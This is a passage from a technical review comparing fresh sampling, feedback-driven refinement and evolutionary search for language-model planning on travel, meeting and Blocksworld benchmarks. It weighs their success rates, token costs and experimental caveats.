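For the two travel tasks, a program subtracts points for each broken constraint and writes a sentence about each fault. A perfect plan scores 0. For meetings, the published code follows the plan line by line, tracking the time and place. It adds one point for a meeting that fits the friend's hours, subtracts two for one that doesn't, and subtracts ten for a line it cannot read. It then lists the friends left out and adds a question about whether the plan could include more people.

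The program reads plans literally. In one example, the traveler arrived early and met Mark at 12:30, when he became free. The plan didn't include a line for waiting until 12:30, so the program's clock still showed an earlier time and it rejected the meeting. (The same plan had a worse mistake later in the day.) Some single attempts may therefore have failed because of their format.

The feedback also contains advice. When a TravelPlanner plan books one night in a room with a two-night minimum, the program suggests staying longer in that city, visiting the cities in another order, or choosing a different room even if it costs more. A person wrote those remedies into the program, so the methods that use feedback also benefit from that person's knowledge of the task.

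All three methods checked plans with the same program, which was nearly exact. In the TravelPlanner test set, the constraints appear only in the text of the request, so Gemini extracted them by majority vote. The benchmark's official server confirmed the resulting scores. Best-of-K used the program only to recognize a valid plan, while refinement and Mind Evolution also showed the program's feedback to the model.

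### Mind Evolution step by step

Mind Evolution is a genetic algorithm. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidates, gives the better ones a higher chance of becoming parents, and combines parents into new candidates. Earlier systems used language models to evolve computer programs, which a later section covers. Here the candidates are plans in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate each problem into code first. The search has these steps:

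1. The model writes five fresh plans in separate conversations.
2. Each conversation continues for three more turns. In each turn the model plays two characters within one answer. A critic goes through the last plan and its feedback and suggests corrections, then an author writes a new plan. After four turns the five conversations have produced 20 plans.
3. For the next generation, the program picks up to five parents for each conversation at random, using a softmax of the plans' scores so that better plans are more likely to be chosen. One conversation in six gets no parents and starts afresh.
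4. The critic reviews the parents and their feedback together, and the author writes one plan that draws on them. Three turns of refinement follow, as before.
5. Four populations, called islands, evolve separately. After each island's turn, the program copies its five best plans to the next island.
6. Every third generation, the program empties the two islands with the lowest average scores. It collects the 15 best plans from all islands, asks the model to choose five good ones that differ substantially from each other, and restarts the emptied islands from those.

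The search ends at the first valid plan or after ten generations. At most, it produces

5 conversations × 4 turns × 4 islands × 10 generations = 800 candidates

The average for TravelPlanner was 174 calls. Steps 3 and 4 favor good plans, while the fresh starts, the islands and the choice of dissimilar plans in step 6 help preserve diversity.

Best-of-K drew up to 800 independent plans. Refinement started from ten new plans and revised each separately for 80 turns, using the same critic and author. Lee and colleagues chose ten conversations over one 800-turn conversation because they rarely saw improvement after turn 80.

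### Results with Gemini 1.5 Flash

The table gives the share of validation problems solved, with the average cost per problem at October 2024 prices.

| Method | TravelPlanner | Trips | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 5.6% | 20.6% | 20.8% |
| Best-of-K | 55.6% ($0.47) | 77.2% ($0.10) | 69.4% ($0.39) |
| Refinement | 82.8% ($2.75) | 74.4% ($3.23) | 62.0% ($2.53) |
| Mind Evolution | 95.6% ($0.29) | 96.2% ($0.17) | 85.0% ($0.52) |

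Lee and colleagues developed their prompts on these validation problems, which could have inflated the results, but Mind Evolution solved almost the same percentages of the separate test problems (95.2%, 94.1% and 83.8%). The team then gave the unsolved test problems to the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, with up to 960 candidates each, and the totals rose to 99.9%, 99.6% and 98.2%. For TravelPlanner, this seems to have raised the average cost only from 28 to 33 cents, because the smaller model had left only 48 of the 1,000 problems unsolved.

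On TravelPlanner, the average success rate per draw greatly overpredicts how many problems best-of-K solves. If every problem had the average 5.6% chance per draw, 100 draws would solve more than 99% of them. Best-of-K failed on 80 of the 180 problems even with up to 800 draws, so the chance of drawing a valid plan must have been close to zero for many of those 80. Even a problem with a one-in-a-thousand chance per draw would remain unsolved after 800 draws only 45% of the time. The 80 failures probably took about three quarters of all the calls, because each used the full 800.

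Best-of-K cost less than Mind Evolution on trips and meetings, so equal spending would have allowed it more draws. On trips, the difference of seven cents per problem would have roughly doubled the 800-draw limit for the problems it failed to solve. Since 800 draws had already failed on those problems, the extra draws would probably have added only a few points, far short of the 19-point gap.

For the meeting problems, Lee and colleagues let the searches run to their limits because a schedule's score doesn't show whether it is the best possible one. Yet the average number of calls was between 406 and 484, about half of 800. Either some runs stopped early or the count leaves something out.

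### Why best-of-K and refinement change places

Refinement beat best-of-K by 27 points on TravelPlanner and lost to it by 7 points on meeting planning. Both gaps are too large to be due to chance. The trip planning result is less clear, because best-of-K led by only nine problems out of 320.

Lee and colleagues suspect that TravelPlanner's unstated rules are responsible. A model that lacks the rule that every restaurant must be different, or that the trip must end where it began, will make the same mistake in draw after draw, so drawing more plans helps little. A single line of feedback reveals the rule, and the model can use it in every later turn of that conversation. In the break-even formula, feedback makes r, the success rate of refined plans, much higher than p.

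This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it. The obvious test would be to rerun best-of-K with all 13 rules in the prompt. If the explanation is right, most of the 27-point gap should disappear, and anyone with a similar task could get the same benefit by writing a better prompt.

Trip and meeting problems both state their constraints in the prompt, so feedback adds less information. It can still identify where a plan went wrong, but refinement produces less varied plans than best-of-K because its 800 plans descend from ten starting points rather than 800. If all ten start with an unworkable order of cities, small repairs may never fix it.

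Mind Evolution used the same feedback as the refinement arm and solved 22 percentage points more of the trip problems. Feedback evidently helps on trips too, if the search can abandon a bad line of revisions and try another. Lee and colleagues also found that Mind Evolution's lead over the other methods appeared to grow with the number of cities.

StegPoet is a harder task, added to show that the search also works on problems that are difficult to formalize. The model has to hide a sequence of 10 to 30 numbers in a poem or story by assigning each number a code word and using the words in the right order, spaced apart. The program reports the message it found in the text and the location of the first error. Best-of-K solved 1 of 101 problems, refinement solved 20, and Mind Evolution solved 47. One misplaced code word makes the whole answer wrong, so a new sample has to get everything right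 at once, while a revision can keep the parts that already work.

### What a long history costs

The cost differences come mostly from text that the model reads. These are the averages per TravelPlanner problem:

| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Input per call | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 472 | 4.4 million | 9,400 | 0.47 million |
| Refinement | 280 | 35.5 million | 127,000 | 0.29 million |
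| Mind Evolution | 174 | 3.1 million | 18,000 | 0.18 million |

Refinement made fewer calls than best-of-K and wrote less, but its average prompt was more than 13 times as long. Each turn of a conversation sends the model everything that came before. Suppose the task takes b tokens and each turn adds h tokens of plan, feedback and criticism. Turn t then reads b + (t−1)h tokens, and a conversation of T turns reads

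Tb + hT(T−1)/2

In long conversations the second term makes up most of the total, and it grows roughly with the square of T. With b = 9,000 and h = 3,000, the model reads 2.7 million tokens in a conversation of 40 turns and 10.2 million in one of 80 turns. It would read only 0.72 million to write 80 plans from scratch.

Mind Evolution avoids this by starting a new conversation every four turns. If each conversation lasts s turns, T plans read

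Tb + hT(s−1)/2

plus the text of the parents. This grows in proportion to T. The factor (s−1)/2 is 1.5 for conversations of four turns and 39.5 for conversations of 80. The parents carry over what earlier conversations achieved, at the price of a few extra plans in each prompt.

Prompt caching cuts the input cost considerably, because each turn's prompt begins with the exact text of the previous one. Only h tokens per turn are new, so in an 80-turn conversation the full-price input falls from 10.2 million tokens to 246,000. The cached input still grows with the square of T, but at a fraction of the price.

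At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, and with 1,000 tokens written per turn, the conversation costs about $85 without caching and $7.20 with it, ignoring any charge for storing the cache. Eighty fresh plans cost about $9.00 without caching and $3.40 with it. Caching therefore reduces the cost of refinement from more than nine times that of fresh plans to about twice. The ratio of $2.75 to $0.47 in Lee and colleagues' results is a poor guide to what the same experiment would cost now.

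Caching does not shorten the prompt, though. In the last turn of the example, 246,000 tokens still have to fit in the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. In *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that this limit forces refinement methods to cut or compress their history. They instead have the model reduce each attempt to short notes on what it established and which approaches failed. A program removes near-duplicates and puts the remaining notes in the prompt for the next batch of parallel attempts.

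Mind Evolution is the cheapest method on TravelPlanner, but it could easily be the slowest. Lee and colleagues update the islands one after another, so a full run needs 160 calls in sequence, with five conversations running in parallel. The refinement arm needs 80 calls in sequence, and best-of-K could send all 800 requests at once.

### Which parts of Mind Evolution matter

Lee and colleagues tested where the gains came from on the TravelPlanner validation set by removing four components and adding them back one by one.

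| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Without the four components | 46.1% |
| Critic added | 71.1% |
| Task-specific strategies and questions added | 76.1% |
| Written feedback added | 91.1% |
| Resets with plans chosen by the model added | 95.6% |

The stripped-down version still had parents, scores, islands and 800 candidates, but it solved fewer problems than best-of-K. Evolution alone therefore seems to help little here. The critic and the written feedback account for 40 of the 49.5 points gained, which fits the idea that discovering the rules is the main difficulty in TravelPlanner.

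These figures depend on the order in which the components were added. The critic was added first, so its gain may include improvements that feedback would otherwise have produced. The strategies and questions came from studying the validation problems and mention some of the unstated rules, such as minimum stays, so the prompt already contained part of the feedback's information before feedback was added. The last increase, from 91.1% to 95.6%, is eight problems out of 180 and could be due to chance.

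A second set of runs tested whether to use more conversations per island or more generations on the hardest trips, those with ten cities. Mind Evolution solved 82.5% with ten conversations and five generations, 87.5% with the default five conversations and ten generations, and 85.0% with four conversations and 13 generations, which had a slightly larger limit of 832 candidates. Lee and colleagues conclude that more generations help, as long as each one still explores broadly.

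The evidence for this is very thin. The validation set has 40 trips with ten cities, so the three results correspond to 33, 35 and 34 solved problems, and a difference of two problems is too small to show which split is best. The evidence for using several islands is somewhat better, since putting all 20 conversations on a single island lowered success from 87.5% to 77.4%, or by about four problems.

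How well the method works also depends on the model. With the same prompts, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 0% in a single attempt to 79.4% on TravelPlanner, and from 20.2% to 86.4% on meeting planning. On trip planning it reached only 48.1%, half of Gemini 1.5 Flash's score.

In *EvoPlan* (2026), a population search solved fewer puzzles than a loop that repairs a single plan, with the same model, checker and budget. The puzzles involved stacking blocks, with misleading names for the actions. On the 67 puzzles that both methods solved, the population search found better plans, averaging 1.25 steps more than the shortest possible solution, against 2.24 for the repair loop. Repairing one plan may be the better use of the budget if any valid plan will do, while a population provides more valid plans to compare on the objective.

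### What newer models leave for search

On Natural Plan, recent models now solve nearly as many problems in a single attempt as Mind Evolution does. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested recent models with one attempt per problem. It also tested a system in which the model writes a formal description of the problem, specialized prompts repair the description up to four times, and a conventional planning program finds the plan. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by a single attempt, then by that system.

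| Model | Calendars | Meetings | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88 → 93.3 | 24 → 53.3 | 2 → 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.9 → 85.3 | 85.3 → 81.3 | 5.3 → 3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0 → 93.0 | 84.4 → 84.0 | 98.4 → 98.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash matched Mind Evolution's meeting score and slightly exceeded its trip score, using one call instead of hundreds. The extra steps made no clear difference for the two stronger models, but they helped GPT-5-mini a great deal on meetings.

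GPT-5.4's score of 5.3% on trips almost certainly does not measure its ability to plan. Natural Plan counts a day of flying toward the stay in both cities. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only toward the stay in the departure city, and GPT-5.4 probably does the same. Best-of-K would be a poor remedy because most draws would repeat the misreading, but one sentence of explanation or feedback might correct it.

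These scores are also not strictly comparable with the older ones. Lee and colleagues' program accepts any itinerary that satisfies the constraints. The official trip metric, as *Object Aligner* (2026) describes it, requires the same cities and days in the same order as a reference answer. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare each plan with the reference, and when it judged the same GPT-5.4 meeting plans three times, the success rate varied by 12 points. Some of the roughly 15% of meeting problems counted as unsolved may therefore be marking errors. Search could add at most about two points on trips with Gemini 3 Flash, and at most between a few and 16 points on meetings.

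TravelPlanner still looks hard to solve in a single attempt, although the closest recent figure comes from a harder version in which the model has to look up the flights and rooms itself. Kimi-K2.5, a leading open model from early 2026, solved 11.8% of the problems in that version. Wu and colleagues trained a far smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, on successful plans and on rewards from a checking program. Its success rate rose from 0.1% to 62.8%, and the share of its plans that obeyed all the commonsense rules rose from 0.1% to 87.4%. Training had therefore taught it most of what Mind Evolution has to find again for each problem.

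Dividing the task into parts also works, even with older models. *TriFlow* (2025) reports 91.1% on the validation set with GPT-4o, using separate stages for retrieval and planning and at most eight refinements. The system in *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) plans transport, rooms, meals and attractions separately under a shared budget. With all the options in the prompt and at most three retries, it solved 94.4%, against 0.6% for direct prompting. Both systems came close to Mind Evolution's 95.6% without a large population of complete plans. However, their limits on refinements and retries are not comparable with 800 candidates, because a retry in the Behavior Forest system can involve several calls.

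Newer benchmarks leave more room for improvement. On *TREK* (2026), a more demanding travel test, GPT-5.6 produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of 533 solvable tasks. Its plans were physically possible 86.3% of the time but met all of the traveler's needs, some of which were implicit in the request, only 50.7% of the time. Best-of-K and refinement could raise the 50.7% figure only if the checking program can also recognize the implicit needs.

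## Planning puzzles with an exact checker

In travel planning, feedback helped partly because it revealed rules missing from the prompt. In planning puzzles, the prompt states every rule and a program can check any plan without error, so the puzzles are a cleaner test of whether refinement does anything that sampling more plans from scratch would not. In experiments with GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, most of refinement's benefit came from having more attempts, although the best-known puzzle was a partial exception.

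### Blocksworld and PDDL

In Blocksworld, a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table into specified towers. It holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. The hand has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block, and unstack it from another block. Finding a plan is easy, because the hand can lay every block on the table and then build the towers. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of blocks grows.

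Researchers usually write such puzzles in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file defines the actions, and a problem file lists the blocks, the facts at the start and the facts that must hold at the end. This is the action for lifting block x off block y:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
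               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

An action's precondition lists what must be true before it, and its effect lists the facts it adds and removes. VAL, a standard checking program, applies a plan's actions in order from the starting state. It rejects the plan at the first action with an unmet precondition, or at the end if a goal is unmet. The check also provides the feedback, since it shows which action failed and which condition was unmet.

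A valid plan can still be a poor one. The usual measure of quality is the number of actions, but when actions have different costs, the shortest plan may not have the lowest total cost. Suppose block A is on B, and in a second tower C is on D, which is on E. The goal is to have A on E, C on B, and D on C. A is heavy, so each action on A costs 5, and every other action costs 1. Each move below takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to place it.

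| | Shortest plan | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | A to table, C onto B, D onto C, A onto E | C to table, D to table, A onto E, C onto B, D onto C |
| Actions | 8 | 10 |
| Cost | 4×5 + 4×1 = 24 | 2×5 + 8×1 = 18 |

Given both plans, best-of-K would keep the first if the objective counted actions and the second if it added up costs.

### Fresh draws against feedback

Early results seemed to favor feedback, but each round of feedback also gave the model another attempt, and repeated attempts alone would have solved some of the problems. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 solved 82% of 50 Blocksworld problems that it had first failed, once VAL's error messages were added to the prompt. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) raised GPT-4's success on 100 problems from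 40% to 88% in the same way.

Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, tested choosing and refinement separately on graph coloring, where each point in a network must get one of a few colors so that no two connected points match. GPT-4 solved 16 of 100 small graphs in one attempt. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from an exact checker, it solved nearly 40, whether the checker reported only that the coloring was wrong, named one error or listed them all. It solved 40 when the same checker instead chose from 15 independent attempts.

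*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the comparison to four puzzles, with 100 problems each. Game of 24 asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four given numbers to make 24. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with the names of actions and facts disguised. The feedback arms ran for up to 15 rounds, and the prompt included all earlier attempts. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

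| Puzzle | One attempt | Told only "wrong" | Told first error | Told all errors | 15 fresh draws | 25 fresh draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

On graph coloring and Mystery Blocksworld, 15 fresh draws did about as well as 15 rounds of feedback. On Game of 24, 15 draws gained 23 points, compared with 33 for first-error feedback, and 25 draws did slightly better than feedback. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes largely from having enough guesses and an exact checker.

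Comparing 25 fresh draws with 15 feedback rounds is fairer than it sounds, because the feedback prompts keep growing. If each failed attempt and its feedback add half the length of the original prompt, the model reads as much text in 15 rounds as in 67 fresh draws. But it writes more plans in the 25 draws, and written tokens cost more than read ones.

Blocksworld fits the conclusion less well. GPT-4 solved 87% of problems with first-error feedback and 68% with the same number of fresh draws, a gap of about three standard errors. Resampling alone accounts for 28 of the 47 points gained, but the rest seems to depend on the content of the feedback. GPT-4 solved only 60% when the checker reported just that the plan was wrong. Stechly and colleagues write that the kind of feedback made very little difference, which is hard to reconcile with the 27-point gap between first-error feedback and being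 told only that the plan was wrong. The 2023 Blocksworld experiment showed a smaller gap in the same direction, 74% against 86% on 50 problems.

One likely reason is that Blocksworld errors are easy to repair. If an action fails because a block has another on top of it, moving the upper block first may fix the plan. By contrast, recoloring one point of a graph often creates a new conflict, and learning that an expression equals 17 gives little idea of how to reach 24. But detailed feedback did not help in Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same structure as Blocksworld, so GPT-4 apparently also needed the error message to be about familiar things.

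Resampling also did well against Tree of Thoughts, a more elaborate method that searches over partial solutions. Tree of Thoughts had solved 74% of the same 100 Game of 24 problems, and Stechly and colleagues estimate that it cost about as much as 150 ordinary attempts with written reasoning. They drew 150 answers without reasoning, which are cheaper, and solved 70%.

### Letting the model check its own plans

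These results depend on the exact checker. When GPT-4 checked its own answers, success fell from 16% to 2% on graph coloring and from 5% to 3% on Game of 24. On Blocksworld it rose from 40% to 55%, well below the success rate of plain resampling with VAL. Keeping the most common of 15 answers, which needs no checker, gave almost the same results as a single attempt.

On graph coloring, GPT-4 wrongly rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings, so the loop usually continued past a correct answer and ended with a wrong one. In the 2023 coloring experiment, 40 of the 100 runs contained a correct coloring at some point, but GPT-4 never recognized it.

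On Blocksworld, GPT-4 was more likely to accept a bad plan. In the experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, it approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were invalid. This overstates its error rate, because the loop stops when GPT-4 approves a plan, so nearly all the final plans have its approval. On a broader sample in the 2024 study, it accepted 64 of 345 invalid plans.

Better instructions can make a model a much better checker. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, told Gemini 1.5 Pro to check a plan in text the way VAL does, by looking up each action's preconditions, testing them and writing out the resulting state. With five votes on each plan, self-checking raised success on Blocksworld from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% that the same loop reached with an exact checker.

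The gain depended heavily on the instructions. On a set with up to seven blocks, ten rounds of checking raised success from 56% to 80%, but only to 58% when the prompt left out the PDDL rules and the procedure. Bohnet and colleagues did not test fresh draws in these comparisons, so the results show that a language model can sometimes replace VAL, but not that its criticism helps more than another draw.

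### LLM-Modulo and reasoning models

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) turned these findings into a general design in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. The language model writes a candidate plan, and outside programs called critics each check one aspect of it. Any errors they find go into the next prompt, and the loop ends when the plan passes every check. The model can also translate plans into the critics' format or draft the PDDL rules for experts to correct.

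Any plan that passes is valid if the critics' rules are right. The loop isn't guaranteed to find a plan, because the model may never write one that passes. Someone also has to build the critics, which is simple for Game of 24 but could be a large project for a factory or a hospital.

LLM-Modulo is refinement with an exact checker, so the 2024 experiments support only part of it. They show that the checker is essential, but on three of the four puzzles, discarding its objections and sampling again would have worked as well or nearly as well.

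The claim in the paper's title has held up less well than its design. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models retrieve plans that resemble their training data instead of working them out. As part of their evidence, they report that GPT-4 solved 34% of Blocksworld problems, but only 4% when the puzzle used misleading names. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, have since become much better at the ordinary puzzle. In *Cost-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Planning* (Zhang and Liu, 2025), DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, solved 95% to 97% of Blocksworld problems that needed 8 to 12 steps, while GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, solved 34% to 39%.

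DeepSeek-R1 had more trouble keeping costs down. Zhang and Liu assigned each type of action a cost, such as 3 for stacking a block and 1 for picking one up. In one of their examples, two six-step plans cost 14 and 11. With no budget in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's valid plans cost roughly 15% more than necessary. With a budget equal to the lowest possible cost, it solved 62% of two-step problems, 2% of six-step problems and none of the longer ones.

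CATS is a Monte Carlo tree search that subtracts each action's cost from the remaining budget and abandons branches that overspend. With GPT-4.1 and the tightest budget, it solved 71% of six-step problems, compared with 2% for GPT-4.1 alone. But on 12-step problems with no budget limit, CATS solved 4%, while GPT-4.1 alone solved 36% in a single attempt.

Zhang and Liu did not test a simpler method, which is to draw K plans from DeepSeek-R1 without mentioning a budget and keep the one with the lowest cost. Nearly all of the plans would be valid, so they would differ mainly in cost, and best-of-K should be most useful in that situation.

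### Simulating one action at a time

Feedback on finished plans may come too late, and a model might do better if it saw the result of each action before choosing the next. Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 102 Blocksworld problems from a planning competition. Each method had 180 seconds per problem.

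The direct arm used plain resampling with an exact checker. Claude wrote a complete plan, a program checked it, and if the plan was invalid, Claude started again with no record of the failure. In the step-by-step arm, Claude used a PDDL simulator that could list the legal actions, carry one out, show the new state and return to the start. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, was a baseline.

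| Method | Problems solved | Tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 65 (63.7%) | 44,705 |
| Step by step | 68 (66.7%) | 254,796 |
| Fast Downward | 87 (85.3%) | none |

The simulator added three solved problems at 5.7 times the tokens per solution. With one run per problem, a difference of three could easily be chance, and each additional solution took nearly five million extra tokens. The direct arm might also have done better if run differently. It used a temperature of 0.2, so its attempts were probably quite alike, and it made them one after another when they could have run in parallel. It typically needed two attempts on the problems it solved and made a median of 15 on those it failed.

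Göbel and colleagues blame the kind of feedback. The simulator confirms that an action is legal and shows where the blocks are, but it doesn't show whether the plan is getting closer to the goal. Claude had to judge that for itself, and on six problems it declared the puzzle unsolvable and stopped early. The direct arm solved four of those six. If Claude had solved those four in the step-by-step arm too, that arm would have reached 72.

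This fits the 2024 results fairly well, in which VAL's message located a fault in a complete plan, so GPT-4 had a specific error to fix. In the simulator, every action can be legal without the plan moving steadily toward the goal. On problems that all the methods solved, the step-by-step plans were at least as long as the direct ones. Göbel and colleagues propose adding an estimate of the distance to the goal after each step, which would test their explanation directly.

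### Restarting from the middle of a plan

Best-of-K wastes computation on long plans because it samples each one from the start, even when the only bad decision came at step 30. *Efficient Test-time Inference for Generative Planning Models with OCL Search* (Gieselmann, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes OCLGen, a search method that restarts from states partway through a plan. It uses two small networks rather than a general-purpose language model. A generator writes actions, and a predictor estimates how many steps remain from a given state. For each type of puzzle, the researchers trained both networks on 100,000 plans from Fast Downward, which were valid but often longer than necessary.

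OCL stands for open-closed list. The open list holds states that the search has reached but not yet explored, and the closed list holds those it has finished with. The search works as follows:

1. The generator writes a few complete plans, and the program records the states along them.
2. The program picks a depth, meaning a number of steps from the start. Among the open states at that depth, it takes the one with the fewest predicted steps remaining.
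3. The generator continues the plan from that state, up to a length limit.
4. Wherever the generator gave its own action a low probability, the program adds the other legal actions as new branches.
5. If a new route reaches a known state in fewer steps, the program keeps the shorter route.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until time runs out, and the program returns the shortest complete plan.

The choice of depth in step 2 corrects a bias toward deeper states. The algorithm A* picks the state with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the number of steps taken and h is the predicted number remaining. A predictor trained on overlong plans makes h too large. Suppose it overestimates by 50%, and two states lie on 40-step plans, one at depth 10 and the other at depth 30. The state at depth 10 gets f = 10 + 45 = 55, and the state at depth 30 gets f = 30 + 15 = 45. A* would pick the deeper state, though neither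 is better, and would neglect early decisions. Comparing states only at the same depth removes this bias. Without this restriction, OCLGen found the shortest plan for 366 of 630 Blocksworld problems, compared with 528 for the full method.

Branching only where the generator is uncertain leaves far fewer states to search. If each state has ten legal actions and the generator is confident 90% of the time, the average number of branches per state is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Ten steps ahead, there are about 600 states instead of ten billion.

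Gieselmann and colleagues also used the search to improve the networks. In each of three rounds, they ran OCLGen on 3,000 training problems and trained both networks further on the shorter plans it found. The table gives the share of problems for which each method found a shortest possible plan in ten minutes. It covers only problems for which a 48-hour search had established the shortest length, which tend to be easier. In Sokoban, the second puzzle, a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them.

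| Method | Networks | Blocksworld | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | original | 13.5% | 51.3% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | original | 28.6% | 59.5% |
| OCLGen | original | 83.8% | 77.1% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | retrained on its own plans | 71.4% | 81.8% |
| OCLGen | retrained on its own plans | 100% | 94.7% |

The paper's introduction compares the last row, which used retrained networks, with the first, which did not. The third row is the fair comparison with best-of-K. In that row, search alone provides 70 of the 86.5 points gained on Blocksworld and 26 of the 43 on Sokoban. The ten-minute limit also excludes the retraining, which took up to 450 hours of search on Blocksworld, not counting the computing time for the training itself.

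Nobody ran best-of-K for ten minutes with the retrained networks, but a smaller test suggests that it would have done far better than 13.5%. Across all 1,000 Blocksworld test problems, the best of ten plans from the original generator averaged 69.5 steps. Ten minutes of sampling, about 24,800 plans per problem, reduced this only to 61.6. After retraining, the best of ten plans averaged 41.4 steps, shorter than the 43.9 that OCLGen achieved in ten minutes with the original networks. Much of best-of-K's poor result was therefore due to a generator that had learned from overlong plans.

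On Sokoban, the share of problems solved by at least one of ten draws fell from 95.8% to 93.4% over the three rounds of retraining. Gieselmann and colleagues suspect that the plans became less varied. Running the full OCLGen search on the retrained networks raised the share to 99.8%.

### Paying for the search once

A delivery company or a warehouse has to solve many tasks with the same rules, and best-of-K starts from scratch on each one. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) has the language model write a Python program that produces a plan for any task in the domain. The candidates are programs instead of plans, and selection happens once per domain.

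The search keeps a population of ten programs. It scores each program by the average length of its plans on five to ten training tasks, with a large penalty for any task the program fails. To create a new program, the search prompts GPT-4o with the PDDL domain and several existing programs, including their scores and error messages. Better programs are more likely to appear in the prompt. GPT-4o then combines and changes these programs to write a new one. After GPT-4o has written ten new programs, the search keeps the best ten of the 20. The search runs for ten generations.

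Murray and colleagues tested the final programs on 30 new tasks in each of eight domains. A program's score on a task is the length of the shortest plan any method found divided by the length of the program's plan, or zero if the program fails. GenePlan averaged 0.91, close to Fast Downward's 0.93 with a 30-minute limit, and its programs took half a second per task. Programs that GPT-4o wrote without this search averaged 0.64.

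Selection was essential to this result. In one variant, every program received the same score, so the search could not favor better programs and GPT-4o's prompt contained no useful scores. This variant cost about as much but averaged only 0.56 over the eight domains.

Finding a program cost $1.82 and took 645 seconds on average. If drawing one plan costs c, sampling K plans for each of n tasks costs nKc. Running the finished program costs almost nothing, so GenePlan is cheaper when

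n > 1.82 / (Kc)

Murray and colleagues used GPT-4o prices of $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, a plan with a 2,000-token prompt and 500 tokens of output costs one cent. GenePlan becomes cheaper than generating one plan per task from the 183rd task, cheaper than generating ten from the 19th, and cheaper than generating 100 from the second. Newer models have different prices, but these change the costs of both methods, so the break-even points depend mostly on the numbers of tokens.

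Measured in time, the break-even point comes later for large K, because the K plans can be generated in parallel. If each batch takes ten seconds, GenePlan is faster overall from the 68th task, whether K is ten or 100. Murray and colleagues compare GenePlan with Fast Downward in the same way. They find that GenePlan becomes faster overall by the second task in a trading domain where Fast Downward is slow, but only after about 355 tasks in a hiking domain where Fast Downward takes less than three seconds.

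These calculations hold only if both methods produce equally good plans and a short program can solve the domain. The paper has no experiment that samples K plans per task, so it doesn't test the first condition. The second fails in Sokoban, where pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle impossible, so no simple strategy works. GPT-4o tried to write a search algorithm instead, but the program solved none of the problems.

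## Fresh attempts against revisions on mathematics and coding problems

The most controlled comparisons of fresh attempts with revisions come from mathematics and programming problems, although these are not planning tasks. Researchers can give both methods the same model, the same number of answers and the same rule for choosing among them, and a program can check the results. The two main studies seem to contradict each other. In the 2024 study, a model trained specifically to revise did slightly better with revisions, while in the 2026 study, reasoning models without that training did better with fresh attempts.

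### A model trained to revise

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model*, tested a version of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, on 500 high-school competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Asking models to correct their own mistakes had mostly failed on problems like these, so they trained the model to do it. They sampled 64 answers to each training problem and built sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one. They favored wrong answers worded similarly to the correct one, so that the model would learn to edit a mistake rather than start over. In testing, they gave the model its four most recent answers and had it write another.

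The share of correct answers rose gradually along the chain and kept rising after the fourth revision, which was as far as the training had gone. But the model also turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, probably because every earlier answer in its training histories was wrong and it had never learned to keep a correct one.

When revisions spoil this many correct answers, the last answer in a chain is a poor choice. Suppose the first answer is right 20% of the time, and each revision fixes a wrong answer 20% of the time and spoils a correct one 38% of the time. The eighth answer is then right only 34% of the time, although 83% of chains contain a correct answer. Snell and colleagues therefore chose from the whole chain, either by majority vote or with a scoring model trained to predict whether an answer is correct. When there were several chains, the scoring model picked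 the best answer in each chain and then the best of those.

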